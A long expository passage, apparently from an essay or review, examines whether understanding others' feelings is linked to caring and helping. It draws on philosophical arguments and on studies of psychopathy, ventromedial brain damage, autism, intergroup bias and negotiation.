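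This finding is still consistent with a link between concern and helping, since the detached groups helped less. Imagination may also still contribute to concern, because people may imagine a victim's feelings without being asked. McAuliffe and colleagues cite research in which people had the same thoughts about a victim when they responded naturally as when they tried to take her perspective. Telling people to stay objective might therefore reduce concern by stopping them from imagining. But the instruction also tells them to remain detached, which could reduce concern directly. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to stop people from imagining the victim's feelings without asking them to feel less.

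The meta-analysis also mostly concerns students who read or heard about a single person in trouble. Without prompting, people may feel much less for a crowd or for someone they dislike.

### A mechanism that needs little mindreading

In Nichols's account, a Concern Mechanism turns the thought that someone is in distress into a feeling that moves one to help. This would explain why people help Elaine when they could leave, since they would still think she was in distress after leaving. The mechanism also specifies where knowing about another's pain connects to caring about it. If a torturer's mechanism did not work, he could represent his prisoner's pain in every detail without being moved by it.

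On this view, Batson's experiments do not show that altruism needs perspective-taking. On average across his studies, nearly a third of the people in the low-empathy groups still helped. The others may also have wanted to help, but not enough to overcome their fear of electric shocks. Nichols suspects that the difference between the groups would largely disappear if helping were easier, for example if it meant returning an elderly person's library books.

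Nichols's main evidence comes from toddlers, who help others well before they understand false beliefs at about four. In a study he cites, mothers recorded how their children responded when someone was upset. At 13 to 15 months the children showed concern on 9 per cent of the occasions that arose naturally, and at 23 to 25 months they did so on 25 per cent. By the later age, children who showed more concern also did more comforting. Yet Nichols doubts that children under two use imagination to understand other minds at all. (He draws further support from autism and psychopathy.)

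Toddlers often comfort people in the wrong way. One 13-month-old looked distressed when he saw a sad adult, then offered the adult his own beloved doll. The psychologist Martin Hoffman took such behaviour as a sign that young children confuse other people's feelings with their own. Nichols replies that the child knew who was sad, because he gave the doll to the adult. The child was self-centred only in assuming that the adult shared his tastes. He wanted to make the adult feel better but didn't understand what the adult would like, whereas a selfish person may know exactly what others like and help them only when it benefits himself.

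This case fits Nichols's view, but it also fits a crude form of simulation. A child who asks himself what would cheer *him* up, and makes no allowance for differences between people, will hand over a doll. Anna makes the same mistake when she likes the band and so assumes that Ben will stay at the party. The toddlers' behavior is good evidence that caring does not require sophisticated perspective-taking, but weaker evidence that it requires no simulation.

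Nichols also leaves open which emotion the mechanism produces. It could be a distinct emotion of sympathy, with its own facial expression and bodily signs. In one study, preschool children whose heart rate slowed were more willing to pack crayons for children in hospital instead of playing. Or it could be a sadness that resembles the other person's, caused by thinking about that person's sorrow. In a study of adults, participants' sad expressions predicted helping better than their sympathetic ones did. If the second possibility is right, the mechanism includes a form of affect sharing after all.

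Nichols expects the feeling, whatever it is, to be hard to switch off. A father may want to stay calm during his daughter's injection so that his worry doesn't frighten her, but find that he can't. The meta-analysis partly fits this, because people who were trying to stay objective still reported concern above the middle of the scale.

### One child ahead of the others

Even if concern produces true altruism, it may not produce right action. In 1995, Batson's group told people about a terminally ill child on a waiting list for treatment. *In Defense of the Moral Significance of Empathy* (Simmons, 2013) describes how people who felt more for her were more willing to move her straight into treatment, ahead of children who were more severely ill or had waited longer. They gained nothing and wanted to help her for her own sake, but the result was unfair to the other children.

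This can happen without any mistake about the facts if someone gives one child's welfare more weight than another's. Suppose, for illustration, that immediate treatment would do the girl 6 points of good and a sicker child 10. Someone who gives both children a welfare weight of 1 will treat the sicker child first. If hearing about the girl raises her welfare weight to 2, her treatment counts for 12 and she goes first, even though the person deciding still knows that the other child needs it more. That person has become more altruistic towards the girl, but fairness requires giving both children equal weight.

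The group that felt less for the girl had been told to stay objective. Given what McAuliffe and colleagues found, the experiment may show mainly that detachment makes people fairer. That would not be reassuring, because it would mean that ordinary listeners, given no instructions, already favor whoever's story they have just heard.

Simmons replies that people who moved the girl up the list had failed to empathise properly with the other children. Perhaps they had, but someone who tries to feel for every child on the list must still decide how much each child's need should count. A principle of fairness settles this, and feeling more for all of them does not. A person could follow that principle without having felt anything for the girl in particular.

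### Whether morality would be better off without empathy

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom builds a general case against empathy from examples like this. By "empathy" he means feeling what one believes others feel. He regards cognitive empathy as morally neutral. He thinks affect sharing does motivate people, but badly, because it works like a spotlight on a few people who are close by. It leads people to favour one victim over many and the near future over the distant one, and it can stir up violence against whoever hurt the person they empathise with. Bloom would rather rely on reason and a more diffuse compassion, which people can have for millions of malaria victims at once.

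Prinz goes further, arguing that people can learn moral values, make moral judgements and act on them without empathy. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) summarises his examples. Killing one innocent person to give organs to five others is wrong, even if empathy for the five might tempt someone to do it. The victim of a theft needs no empathy to judge that the thief did wrong, and some wrongs have no obvious victim to feel for. Prinz thinks anger and guilt motivate action much more strongly than empathy does. He cites a study in which people who had given shocks to an innocent person became far more willing to make fund-raising calls for a charity. He recommends judging types of action, such as stealing or torture, and deliberately not thinking about particular victims.

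Prinz says that empathy hardly motivates anyone, and also that it leads people to favour those they feel for. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, see a contradiction between these claims. But a weak motive can have a large effect when little opposes it. Prinz could consistently say that empathy is too weak to make people accept a sacrifice, such as taking electric shocks for someone else, but strong enough to bias decisions that require none, such as whether to move a child up a waiting list.

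Persson and Savulescu's objection to Prinz's alternative, which relies on anger and guilt, is more damaging. Adults can teach children to be outraged by theft, but they have also taught them to be outraged by work on Sundays and consensual sex between men. To explain why theft is wrong and these are not, people have to refer to the harm it does, and Persson and Savulescu doubt that this would much move anyone who had never empathised with a victim. Anger is also useless when nobody is to blame, as after an earthquake. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* adds that emotions in general respond to particular situations and people, so if partiality disqualifies empathy, it should also disqualify anger and guilt.

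Simmons tries to show that the right kind of empathy already includes caring. Suppose Ben has a headache and wants it to stop. If Anna only understands this, she may be indifferent. But if she fully shares Ben's concern, the headache matters to her as it matters to him, so she must also want it to stop. According to Simmons, someone who gets so upset that he turns away has stopped empathising at the same moment that he stopped caring.

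But Anna could copy Ben's concern exactly and end up worried about her own head, much as Ruphurt felt the wombat's pain in his own leg. To get the result Simmons wants, she must share it as a concern about Ben, and then she cares about Ben by definition. Simmons has described a state in which knowing and caring go together, but he hasn't shown that knowing more would lead anyone to that state.

Simmons is also less certain that caring always requires empathy. People feel sorry for a small child whose parents have just died, even if the child is too young to understand and is playing happily. Simmons suggests that they empathise with what the child would feel if he understood. He concedes that if this doesn't count as empathy, then empathy is only typically necessary for concern.

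Persson and Savulescu accept most of Bloom's complaints about empathy but think people should direct it rather than remove it. They define empathy as imagining what another person feels, which need not involve feeling it oneself. Real pain moves people to end it, so imagined pain that resembles it can move them too, though less strongly. When people attribute the imagined pain to somebody else, they want to end that person's pain. Concern and compassion are as biased towards people who are near and familiar as empathy is, which Persson and Savulescu explain by saying that empathy produces them. People can also act from habit, as when someone pulls a pedestrian back from a bus without imagining anything, but they may have acquired the habit through earlier empathy.

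This kind of imagination is partly voluntary, so reason can direct it. A smoker who barely worries about getting cancer in thirty years can make herself imagine it in detail. Someone repelled by a dirty or deformed stranger can recognise that these features do not make the stranger's pain matter less, and then try to imagine that pain. People can imagine the suffering of one member of a large group and remind themselves that everyone else's is just as real. Persson and Savulescu expect this to reduce the biases but not remove them. They admit that people may devise fair policies best without empathy, but doubt that people would be motivated enough to carry them out.

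Their proposal depends on whether deliberately imagining someone's suffering increases concern, and the meta-analysis's estimate of 0.08 is discouraging. They could answer that most of those experiments used victims who already attracted sympathy, whereas their method is meant for people who attract little. The few results on victims from another social group don't support this answer, since imagining their suffering seemed if anything to lower concern, although McAuliffe and colleagues suspect that this was a chance finding. Compassion training offers better support. Several research groups have found that people who practised feeling concern for others helped more than people who received other kinds of training, but such practice requires much more effort than reading an instruction to imagine how a stranger feels.

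## Psychopathy, brain damage and autism as tests of separation

The volunteers in Batson's experiments and in the training studies were mostly people who could feel concern, and the researchers could only strengthen or weaken it. Clinical researchers study people in whom understanding or concern seems to be largely missing. On the usual account, psychopathic people understand others well but care little about them, while autistic people care about others but find it hard to work out what they think and feel. Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. If that account is right, concern and understanding must depend at least partly on different processes. One condition alone would be weaker evidence, because a single system might produce both, with concern failing first because it is more demanding.

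In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood, Bird and colleagues looked for the pattern in the general population. According to a systematic review, *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, their sample was 110 people aged 18 to 33 who rated their own psychopathic and autistic traits. People with more psychopathic traits tended to share other people's feelings less, but were not worse at taking their perspective. People with more autistic traits tended to be worse at taking others' perspective, but did not share their feelings less.

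These results separate knowing what others feel from sharing their feelings, but not from caring about them. Brazil, Kurganov and colleagues (2024), in *Feeling, Caring, Knowing Revisited*, note that most studies of the two conditions divide empathy into only emotional and cognitive parts, and they add a motivational part. This third part is needed to describe the exhausted nurse, who no longer shares her patients' feelings but still wants them to get better.

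### What psychopathic people understand

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and a lack of guilt. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* reports that about 1 per cent of people have high levels of these traits. Most researchers assess psychopathy using a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, explains that the checklist covers both emotional and interpersonal symptoms, such as charm without remorse, and socially deviant behaviour, such as early crime and impulsiveness. Two people can therefore get the same high score even if one is mainly cold and the other mainly reckless.

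The checklist is also a problem for using psychopathy as evidence because, as Denham points out, the diagnostic criteria include both a lack of empathy and a lack of moral motivation. Researchers who select people for having both will find the two together, whatever the cause.

The evidence that psychopathic people understand others is fairly good. Bollard describes an experiment by James Blair and colleagues in which 25 psychopathic and 25 other people had to explain the behaviour of story characters by working out what the characters thought and felt. The two groups did equally well. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys and other boys. Those with psychopathic tendencies did about as well as the other boys on such tasks. Everyday manipulation is also evidence, since a swindler has to know what his victim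 will believe.

Some of the evidence of indifference comes from case reports. Bollard retells one about Pete, a seventeen-year-old whose sick mother, visibly in pain, asked him to fetch some things from the shops. He refused, and his indifference shocked her. Another psychopathic man, asked whether he felt bad about hurting people, said he sometimes did, but that mostly it was like "the last time you squashed a bug".

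In 1995, Blair proposed an explanation for this combination. Some animals stop attacking when their opponent shows submission, and he suggested that signs of distress stop people in a similar way. A child who hits her brother and sees him cry feels bad and stops. After this happens many times, the thought of hitting someone becomes unpleasant in itself. If the mechanism doesn't work, she can still learn that hitting is against the rules, but she never comes to dislike it. Blair later gave more weight to general problems with decision-making, because psychopathic people turned out to have those too.

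Blair's mechanism, like Nichols's Concern Mechanism, requires little mindreading. It responds to sad faces and cries, while Nichols's responds to the thought that someone is in distress. In support of Blair, Bollard cites research in which psychopathic people had unusually weak bodily reactions to distressed faces and voices. Blair also predicted that they would be less sensitive to the difference between moral rules, such as the one against hitting, and conventions, such as the one against talking in class. Denham reports that some studies have found this and others have not.

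### Having an ability and using it

The *ability* to empathize is distinct from the *propensity* to do so. A person may be able to work out or share what another feels when asked, but seldom do so otherwise, just as someone good at arithmetic may pay restaurant bills without checking them.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes a 2013 brain-scan study in which Harma Meffert and colleagues tested this. Psychopathic adults and a comparison group first watched clips of someone hurting another person's hand. They then watched while imagining what that person felt, and finally experienced what the clips had shown. When the psychopathic adults just watched, their brain activity overlapped less with their response to their own pain than the comparison group's did. When they were asked to imagine the other person's feelings, the overlap was similar in both groups.

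In 2018, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found something similar for taking another's visual perspective. In their task, a cartoon figure stands in a room with dots on the walls, and the participant has to say how many dots she can see. Most people answer more slowly if the figure sees a different number, which suggests that they work out its view without being asked. The mismatch slowed psychopathic prisoners less, although they could report the figure's view when that was the task. An arrow in place of the figure can also slow people down, so the effect may have more to do with attention than with mindreading. *Rational, emotional, or both* finds the same contrast across several studies. People with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task explicitly demands perspective-taking, and considerably worse when it doesn't.

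These findings make psychopathy a less convincing example of knowing without caring. The torturer in the opening example knows throughout that his prisoner is terrified, whereas a psychopathic mugger may be able to imagine his victim's terror but never do so. The experiments don't rule out that he might feel some concern if he did. To support separation, researchers need to show that psychopathic people don't care even while they are using their understanding of what others feel.

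A swindler lying to a widow certainly uses some of it, since he has to keep track of what she believes and hopes for. But he could do that without imagining how she will feel when her savings are gone. Experiments that ask people to imagine another's pain test this kind of imagining more directly, and their results conflict with Meffert's. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners, of whom 37 scored 30 or more on Hare's checklist, and concluded that imagining another person in pain does not evoke empathy in highly psychopathic people. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* showed 100 female students pictures of injuries and measured a brain wave that reflects sustained attention to things that matter to the viewer. The more callous students had a weaker response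 when they imagined the injury happening to someone else, but not when they imagined it happening to themselves.

If these results are right, callous people can imagine pain without difficulty but differ from others in how they respond when the pain is someone else's. That would support separation better than Meffert's results do. But measuring brain activity is a poor substitute for observing whether people help. A better experiment would ask psychopathic people to imagine someone's pain, check that they had judged it accurately, and then give them a chance to relieve it at some sacrifice to themselves. If they judged the pain as well as others did but helped less, this would be evidence that the same person can, at the same time, understand another's pain normally and care less about relieving it.

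A low propensity to empathize may also result from not caring. A father sleeps through traffic but wakes when his baby whimpers, because the baby matters to him. If psychopathic people seldom register other people's fear because it doesn't matter to them, their poor attention results from their indifference and can't explain it.

Some philosophers would deny that an indifferent person fully understands what he sees. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, examines Iris Murdoch's view that people must be morally responsive to understand a situation reliably and accurately. On that view, as on Marshall's, the psychopathic person misses something however well he does on mindreading tests. Those tests can't show whether the view is right, because it counts responding as part of understanding.

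### How much is missing

Jarkko Jalava, Stephanie Griffiths and Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen argue that the differences between psychopathic and other offenders are small and inconsistent, and that philosophers have relied on a few positive findings while overlooking studies that found no difference. A small average difference does little to identify a person who lacks a capacity altogether. If psychopathic prisoners scored half a standard deviation below other prisoners on a test of affect sharing, and scores in both groups were equally spread out, about 31 per cent of the psychopathic prisoners would still score above the other group's average.

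Denham has similar doubts. She cites several studies that found no profound deficit in affect sharing, including one in which psychopathic people responded to others' distress as strongly as the comparison group. She also cites Decety's conclusion that psychopathic people differ in brain regions associated with concern, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rather than in those most associated with sharing feelings. If so, some people may share another's distress and still not care about it. That would be a more surprising separation than the textbook one, because sharing a feeling is supposed to turn knowledge into a motive.

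These doubts also affect Denham's question of whether people need affect sharing to develop moral motivation. Psychopathy seemed to suggest that they do, but Maibom's alternative explanation, a general lack of fear, would fit the same facts. Denham replies by pointing to autistic people, who often have trouble with mindreading. Most still share others' distress and are not especially prone to break moral rules. Across the two conditions, moral motivation is associated with affect sharing rather than mindreading.

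That comparison counts against the idea that morality depends mainly on mindreading, but it doesn't refute Maibom. Autistic people are not known for fearlessness, so her proposal also predicts that they will be morally motivated. And if psychopathic people's affect sharing is closer to normal than is usually taught, the contrast Denham relies on is weaker. She herself calls the evidence from psychopathology mixed and inconclusive.

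### Working for a stranger after brain damage

People who are born with a condition, or develop it in childhood, may differ from others in many ways at once. An injury in adulthood affects a mind that developed in the ordinary way, so it can give better evidence about causes. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) compared 25 patients with damage to that region, mostly caused by bleeding around the brain, with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 people with no brain damage.

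The task resembled the one in which volunteers squeezed a handle to spare someone shocks. On each of 150 trials, a participant could rest and earn one credit, or squeeze and earn between two and ten. The credits, which were worth money, went to the participant on half of the trials and to a stranger on the other half. The participant had seen only the stranger's gloved hand, waving from behind a door. Patients who refused to work for the stranger gained only a rest, whereas in most money games a person who gives less keeps more, so a patient who seems mean may just want money more.

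Patients with ventromedial damage earned about a quarter less for the stranger than either comparison group did. They earned about as much for themselves as the others. To find out why, Lockwood and colleagues fitted a model in which the cost of effort rises with its square:

value of squeezing = credits − K × (effort level)²

The effort levels run from 2 to 6. A higher K means that effort puts the person off more, and each participant had one K for working for themselves and another for working for the stranger. Compared with patients who had damage elsewhere, those with ventromedial damage had almost the same K for themselves, but their K for the stranger was 2.18 times as high. The following example uses invented values of K with this ratio, for an offer of six credits at effort level 4.

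| Who squeezes, and for whom | K | Value of squeezing | Choice (resting is worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either patient, for herself | 0.10 | 6 − 1.6 = 4.4 | Squeezes |
| Patient with damage elsewhere, for the stranger | 0.16 | 6 − 2.56 = 3.44 | Squeezes |
| Patient with ventromedial damage, for the stranger | 0.35 | 6 − 5.6 = 0.4 | Rests |

The result can also be put in terms of the welfare weight w. A person works for the stranger if the extra credits exceed the K for the stranger times the squared effort. Multiplying both sides by the ratio of her two Ks gives

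(K for self ÷ K for stranger) × extra credits > K for self × (effort level)²

The right-hand side is the disutility of the effort to her when she works for herself, so the ratio on the left acts as her welfare weight for the stranger. In the example, this weight is 0.10/0.16, or about 0.63, for the patient with damage elsewhere and 0.10/0.35, or about 0.29, for the patient with ventromedial damage. By the study's estimates, ventromedial damage was associated with a welfare weight less than half as large.

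After choosing to squeeze, patients with ventromedial damage also reached the required force less often for the stranger (87 per cent of trials) than for themselves (95 per cent). People without brain damage reached it on about 97 per cent of trials for both. The patients' success when squeezing for themselves shows that they were strong enough, and Lockwood and colleagues suggest that they sometimes decided to help without then making the effort.

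Poor mindreading probably does not explain these results, since the screen displayed the stranger's reward and nobody needs much insight to know that a stranger would like more money. The injury seems to have reduced the motive to benefit someone else while sparing the motive to benefit oneself and the understanding of the stakes. This is good evidence that the two motives are causally separable. The evidence about empathy is less direct, because the published analyses include no measure of how well the patients understood or shared other people's feelings. Other lesion studies link the region to learning from other people's outcomes and to social influence, so the same injury may weaken both the ability to model others and the motive to benefit them.

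The effects of ventromedial damage also varied with its location. Damage near the midline was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger. Among the ventromedial patients, those with damage further to the side were more willing than the rest to work for the stranger and less willing to work for themselves. These finer comparisons rest on few patients, since the researchers examined any spot damaged in at least five people. The study was also not preregistered, and the experimenters knew who had which injury.

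In *Feeling for others*, Maibom argues from cases of frontal lobe damage that someone can be motivated not to harm others without being able to feel empathy or sympathy. She suggests that people with such damage may refrain for reasons such as fear of being hurt themselves or reluctance to prolong a cycle of violence. This is compatible with Lockwood's findings, because refraining from harm usually takes less effort than helping. But people injured as adults may retain habits and principles they acquired when they could feel for others.

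### Kennett's argument from autism

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argues that some people become moral without relying on empathy. As Bollard sets out the argument, psychopathic and autistic people both lack empathy, but many autistic people are conscientious, so the usual explanation of why psychopathic people are amoral, that they lack empathy, can't be right. According to Kennett, autistic people have "reverence for reason", a concern to find out what they ought to do and then do it, and psychopathic people lack it. She takes this as support for Kant, who based morality on reason, against Hume, who based it on sympathy.

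Kennett draws on self-descriptions by autistic people, most of them without intellectual disability. Temple Grandin, who has compared herself to "an anthropologist on Mars", built up a mental library of scenes, like videotapes, showing how people behaved in different situations. She replays them to predict what someone will do. Jim Sinclair recalls being with a person who was sobbing with grief. He could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but he didn't know what, and the person was in no state to answer questions. He eventually worked out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett thinks he was trying to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be.

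Bollard objects that the two groups lack different things. In one experiment, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than others to notice, but when they noticed, they reacted emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children did. In another experiment, autistic adults had trouble inferring what people in photographs were feeling, but once the experimenters told them, their emotional reactions were like everyone else's. Sinclair himself describes the problem as "not understanding rather than not caring".

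In these experiments, another's distress seems to motivate participants to help as it normally would once they know about it, but they often miss it. The cases are therefore good evidence that concern doesn't require skilled mindreading, as Nichols also argues, but poor evidence that morality doesn't require feeling for others. Some understanding was still necessary, since the children who missed the injury did not respond to it.

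Bollard also questions what moved Sinclair. He may have wanted to do his duty, as Kennett supposes. He may have wanted to fit in by doing what people normally do when someone cries, or he may have been upset by the tears and wanted to comfort the person. Any of these motives would have led him to touch the person in the same way, but only the first is reverence for reason. Bollard adds that even Kant thought people should seek out the poor and not avoid sickrooms, partly because the fellow-feeling this arouses helps them do their duty.

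### Replies on behalf of Hume

*Caring and Empathy* (Driver, 2010) describes a puzzle that Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith set out in three conflicting claims: empathy is the only source of morality, so people without it should have no morality; autistic people show a lack of empathy; and autistic people show a sense of morality. The psychologists and philosophers who answered Kennett disagree about which claim to reject. Kennett rejects the first. The philosopher Michael Slote replies that some autistic people do have empathy, and that those in Kennett's examples seem to want to fit in or please others more than to act morally.

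There is some evidence against Slote's second suggestion. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) found that autistic participants endorsed "binding" moral values, such as loyalty and respect for authority, less than others did, and reported lower levels of the emotions that come from comparing oneself with other people. Someone whose morality was mainly a way of fitting in would probably care a good deal about loyalty, authority and how they compare with others. But these are group averages, so we can't tell from them what motivated Sinclair.

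Victoria McGeer, another philosopher, thinks that autistic people's moral concern may come partly from a strong desire for order, which is a feeling but not empathy. Driver argues that a follower of Hume needs to say only that moral agents care, and care about whether they are caring in the right way. A doctor sorting casualties after a disaster couldn't do her job if she felt what each patient feels, but she still cares about them and about treating them in the right order. On Driver's view, autistic people have this kind of care but lack some of the information they need to act on it.

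Driver's answer keeps Hume's general idea that morality rests on desire. But if caring about doing right is enough, then feeling what another feels is no longer essential, which is much of what Kennett wanted to show. They still disagree about whether the concern to do right is itself a desire or comes from reason, and experiments on autism are unlikely to settle that.

De Vignemont and Frith question whether autism challenges Hume at all. In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, they distinguish an egocentric from an allocentric stance towards other people. *Egocentrism, allocentrism, and Asperger syndrome* (2005) explains this distinction by analogy with vision. A person can locate a chair as "two steps to my left" or as "next to the window". Similarly, Anna can think of Ben as "you", someone whose headache affects her evening, or as "he", someone who has a headache whether she is there or not.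 The 2005 paper suggests that the two stances are disconnected in people with Asperger syndrome, a former diagnosis for some autistic people.

The distinction would fit some of Bollard's examples. Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old, left his family in a Mexican border town and walked ten miles back to their hotel without telling anyone. It didn't occur to him that they would worry. He could have known that parents worry about missing children without connecting this to his own parents that afternoon. If so, a person can hold sincere principles about everyone's welfare and fail to see when they apply. But the proposal is about how autistic people represent others, and doesn't by itself explain where their concern for others comes from.

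Felletti, in *What Autism Can Tell Us*, concludes more narrowly that research on autism suggests perspective-taking matters to moral reasoning, but can't show how much affect sharing matters. She cites research in which autistic people, unlike others, did not judge accidental and attempted harms differently. Most people blame someone who tries to poison a friend and fails more than someone who poisons a friend by accident, and telling the two apart requires thinking about what each person believed. Her point about affect sharing seems right, because autistic people's affect sharing is largely intact, so studying them can't show what morality would be like without it.

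### Unrecognised feelings and mutual misunderstanding

Affect sharing is weak in some autistic people, but autism may not be the cause. *Alexithymia* is difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. By common estimates, about half of autistic people have it, as do some non-autistic people. In 2010, Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned autistic and non-autistic people while someone close to them received painful stimulation. The response in the insula was weaker in people with more alexithymia, whether or not they were autistic, and autism itself made no detectable difference. In the sample of 110 described in *Dissecting empathy*, alexithymia also contributed to affect sharing independently of psychopathic traits.

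Simulation theory suggests how alexithymia could interfere with recognizing what others feel. On the standard account, Anna has to classify her simulated state before she attributes it to Ben. If alexithymia keeps her from telling whether she is anxious, angry or just tired, she may feel something on his behalf and still not know what he feels. Her concern for him could be entirely normal. Studies that compare autistic with non-autistic people but don't measure alexithymia may therefore attribute to autism itself a difficulty that only some autistic people have.

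The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has challenged the assumption that the difficulty lies only with autistic people. In 2012 he described a *double empathy problem*, in which people with very different experiences of the world have trouble understanding each other. On this view, non-autistic people should misread autistic people as well as the reverse. Simulation theory predicts the same. If Anna is not autistic and Sinclair is, each one's own reactions are an equally poor guide to the other's. Milton's idea also predicts that autistic people understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people, but tests of this have had mixed results.

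The idea affects how we should interpret behaviour that seems uncaring. When the neurologist Oliver Sacks first visited Grandin, he was tired and thirsty after a long journey, and she did not notice or offer him a drink. But when Sacks later told her about a young man whose violent tics had led him to gouge out his own eyes, she was deeply affected. Someone who had seen only their first meeting could easily have mistaken her failure to notice his thirst for indifference to other people.

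## How the link can be weakened or reversed

Some people, unlike Grandin, read others easily but still fail to respond to suffering, or even enjoy it, because of who the sufferer is. A football fan may take an electric shock to spare a fellow fan but refuse to take one for a rival, although he knows the shock would hurt both equally.

### An unfair player gets a shock

In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) tested whether people respond less to the pain of someone who has treated them unfairly. Sixteen men and sixteen women played a money game with two actors. In each round, the volunteer could keep ten points or send them to the other player, tripling them. The other player could then return up to ten points, which were also tripled. A volunteer who got ten back ended up with 30, while one who got two back ended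 up with six, fewer than the original ten. One actor usually returned a lot and the other very little.

The volunteer then lay in a scanner with an actor on each side and could see all three people's hands in mirrors. Coloured arrows signalled who was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt. When the fair player was in pain, activity in the insula rose in both sexes. When the unfair player was in pain, it rose slightly less in women, though the difference was not significant, and did not rise in men. Men also had more activity in the nucleus accumbens, the reward region that Ruzal's group inhibited in rats, when the unfair player was in pain than when the fair one was. This difference was larger in men who expressed a stronger desire for revenge.

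The contrast between men and women is uncertain. Singer and colleagues suggest that physical punishment may appeal more to men than financial or psychological punishment, and they call for further experiments. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* cites a meta-analysis that did not support the idea that women are more forgiving. The men's result is also hard to interpret, because the arrows indicated that the unfair player was in pain, but nobody checked whether the men imagined that pain. They may have done so and not minded, or not thought about it.

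A later experiment suggests that disliking people does not stop the brain from registering what they do. In *Is Brain Activity during Action Observation Modulated by the Perceived Fairness*, volunteers played with a fair and an unfair partner and then watched both perform hand actions. Their brains responded strongly to both partners' actions, with only subtle differences. But following a hand movement requires much less than imagining pain, so the result may not extend to empathy for pain.

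### Rivals, enemies and outsiders

In 2010, Grit Hein's group studied football fans who saw supporters of their own team and of a rival team receive shocks. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* (Molenberghs and Louis, 2018), the insula responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain than to a rival's. In a later session, the fans could help the other man by taking half of his shocks themselves. Fans with a larger difference in insula response also favoured fellow fans more when deciding whom to help. The more a fan's striatum responded to a rival's pain, the less likely he was to help that rival.

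Big Think reports that the volunteers were 16 men from Zurich, who could help the other man, watch a football video instead, or watch him suffer. They helped rivals less than fellow fans but chose to watch the suffering only nine times in all. Most of the refusals therefore look more like indifference than cruelty.

The best evidence of pleasure at a rival's misfortune comes from Mina Cikara's research on baseball fans. According to Molenberghs and Louis, the fans enjoyed seeing a rival team fail even when it was playing a neutral team. Their striatum also responded, more strongly in fans who said they were more likely to harm a supporter of the rival team. A rival's defeat can help one's own team in the league, so some of the pleasure may have been self-interest. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why the striatal response was linked to the reported likelihood of harming a supporter,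 which looks more like a negative welfare weight.

A fan who enjoys a rival's failure as a failure has to understand that it is bad for the rival. The link between empathy and motivation is therefore reversed in him, as it is in the torturer who wants the pain itself.

People do not always feel less concern for members of other groups. In *Bounded Empathy* (2011), people felt worst about misfortunes that befell members of groups they pitied and least bad about those that befell members of groups they envied, though both were outsiders. Competition also matters. Molenberghs and Louis describe a study in which students' brains responded less to the pain of students from a competing university, but showed no such reduction for students from a university that did not threaten their own university's status. Even arbitrary groups can affect empathy. Cikara, Bruneau and Saxe (2011), in *Intergroup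 Failures of Empathy*, cite research in which children randomly assigned to teams felt more for a rejected teammate than for a rejected child on the other team. But in a brain-scan study of Chinese and white volunteers, race affected how strongly they responded to someone's pain, while random assignment to mixed-race teams made no detectable difference.

Brain studies also disagree about where group differences in empathy appear. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition*, a meta-analysis, found that studies of empathy showed a stronger response to ingroup members in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps people work out what others think and want, but not in the insula. People may therefore think less about what outsiders are going through, as well as care less about it. Hostility can have a similar effect on how people respond to everyone. *Exposure to hate speech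 deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms* reports that about fifteen minutes of hate speech reduced activity in another region involved in understanding minds when people considered someone's pain, whether the sufferer was Polish or Arab.

Enemies may be an exception, because it is useful to know what they will do next. In another study that Molenberghs and Louis describe, Israelis, Arabs and South Americans read about people in physical or emotional pain. Brain regions involved in understanding minds responded less to the emotional pain of people from a distant group than to that of people from the reader's own group. Israelis and Arabs showed no such difference when reading about each other, though they reported less compassion for each other than for their own side. Brain activity doesn't show how well they understood each other, but the results are consistent with people continuing to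 think about an enemy's mind while caring less about his suffering.

### Reading the other side of the table

Negotiators can benefit from understanding an opponent whether or not they care about him. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, had business students negotiate the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not agree on price alone. But the seller was planning a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. They could reach a deal if they discovered this and combined a lower price with a promise of work.

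Of the 35 pairs in the first study, 24 succeeded. Pairs who said they were more inclined to take other people's perspectives succeeded more often, while pairs who said they were more sympathetic did not. But the students answered these questions a week after negotiating, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

In a second study, with 76 pairs, some buyers were told to imagine what the seller was thinking and what his interests were, others to imagine what he was feeling, and the rest to focus on their own role.

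| Buyer's instructions | Pairs reaching a deal | Seller's satisfaction with treatment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on own role | 39% | 5.0 |
| Imagine the seller's feelings | 54% | 6.3 |
| Imagine the seller's thoughts and interests | 76% | 5.7 |

Buyers who imagined the seller's thoughts did clearly better than buyers who focused on their own role (p = 0.01). Buyers who imagined his feelings did not do detectably better than those who focused on their own role (p = 0.30), though the sellers liked how they behaved. *It Pays to Know Your Opponent*, a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, advises negotiators to take an opponent's perspective rather than empathise with him. The evidence for preferring one approach to the other is weaker than this advice suggests, because the difference between buyers who imagined thoughts (76 per cent) and those who imagined feelings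 (54 per cent) was not significant (p = 0.089).

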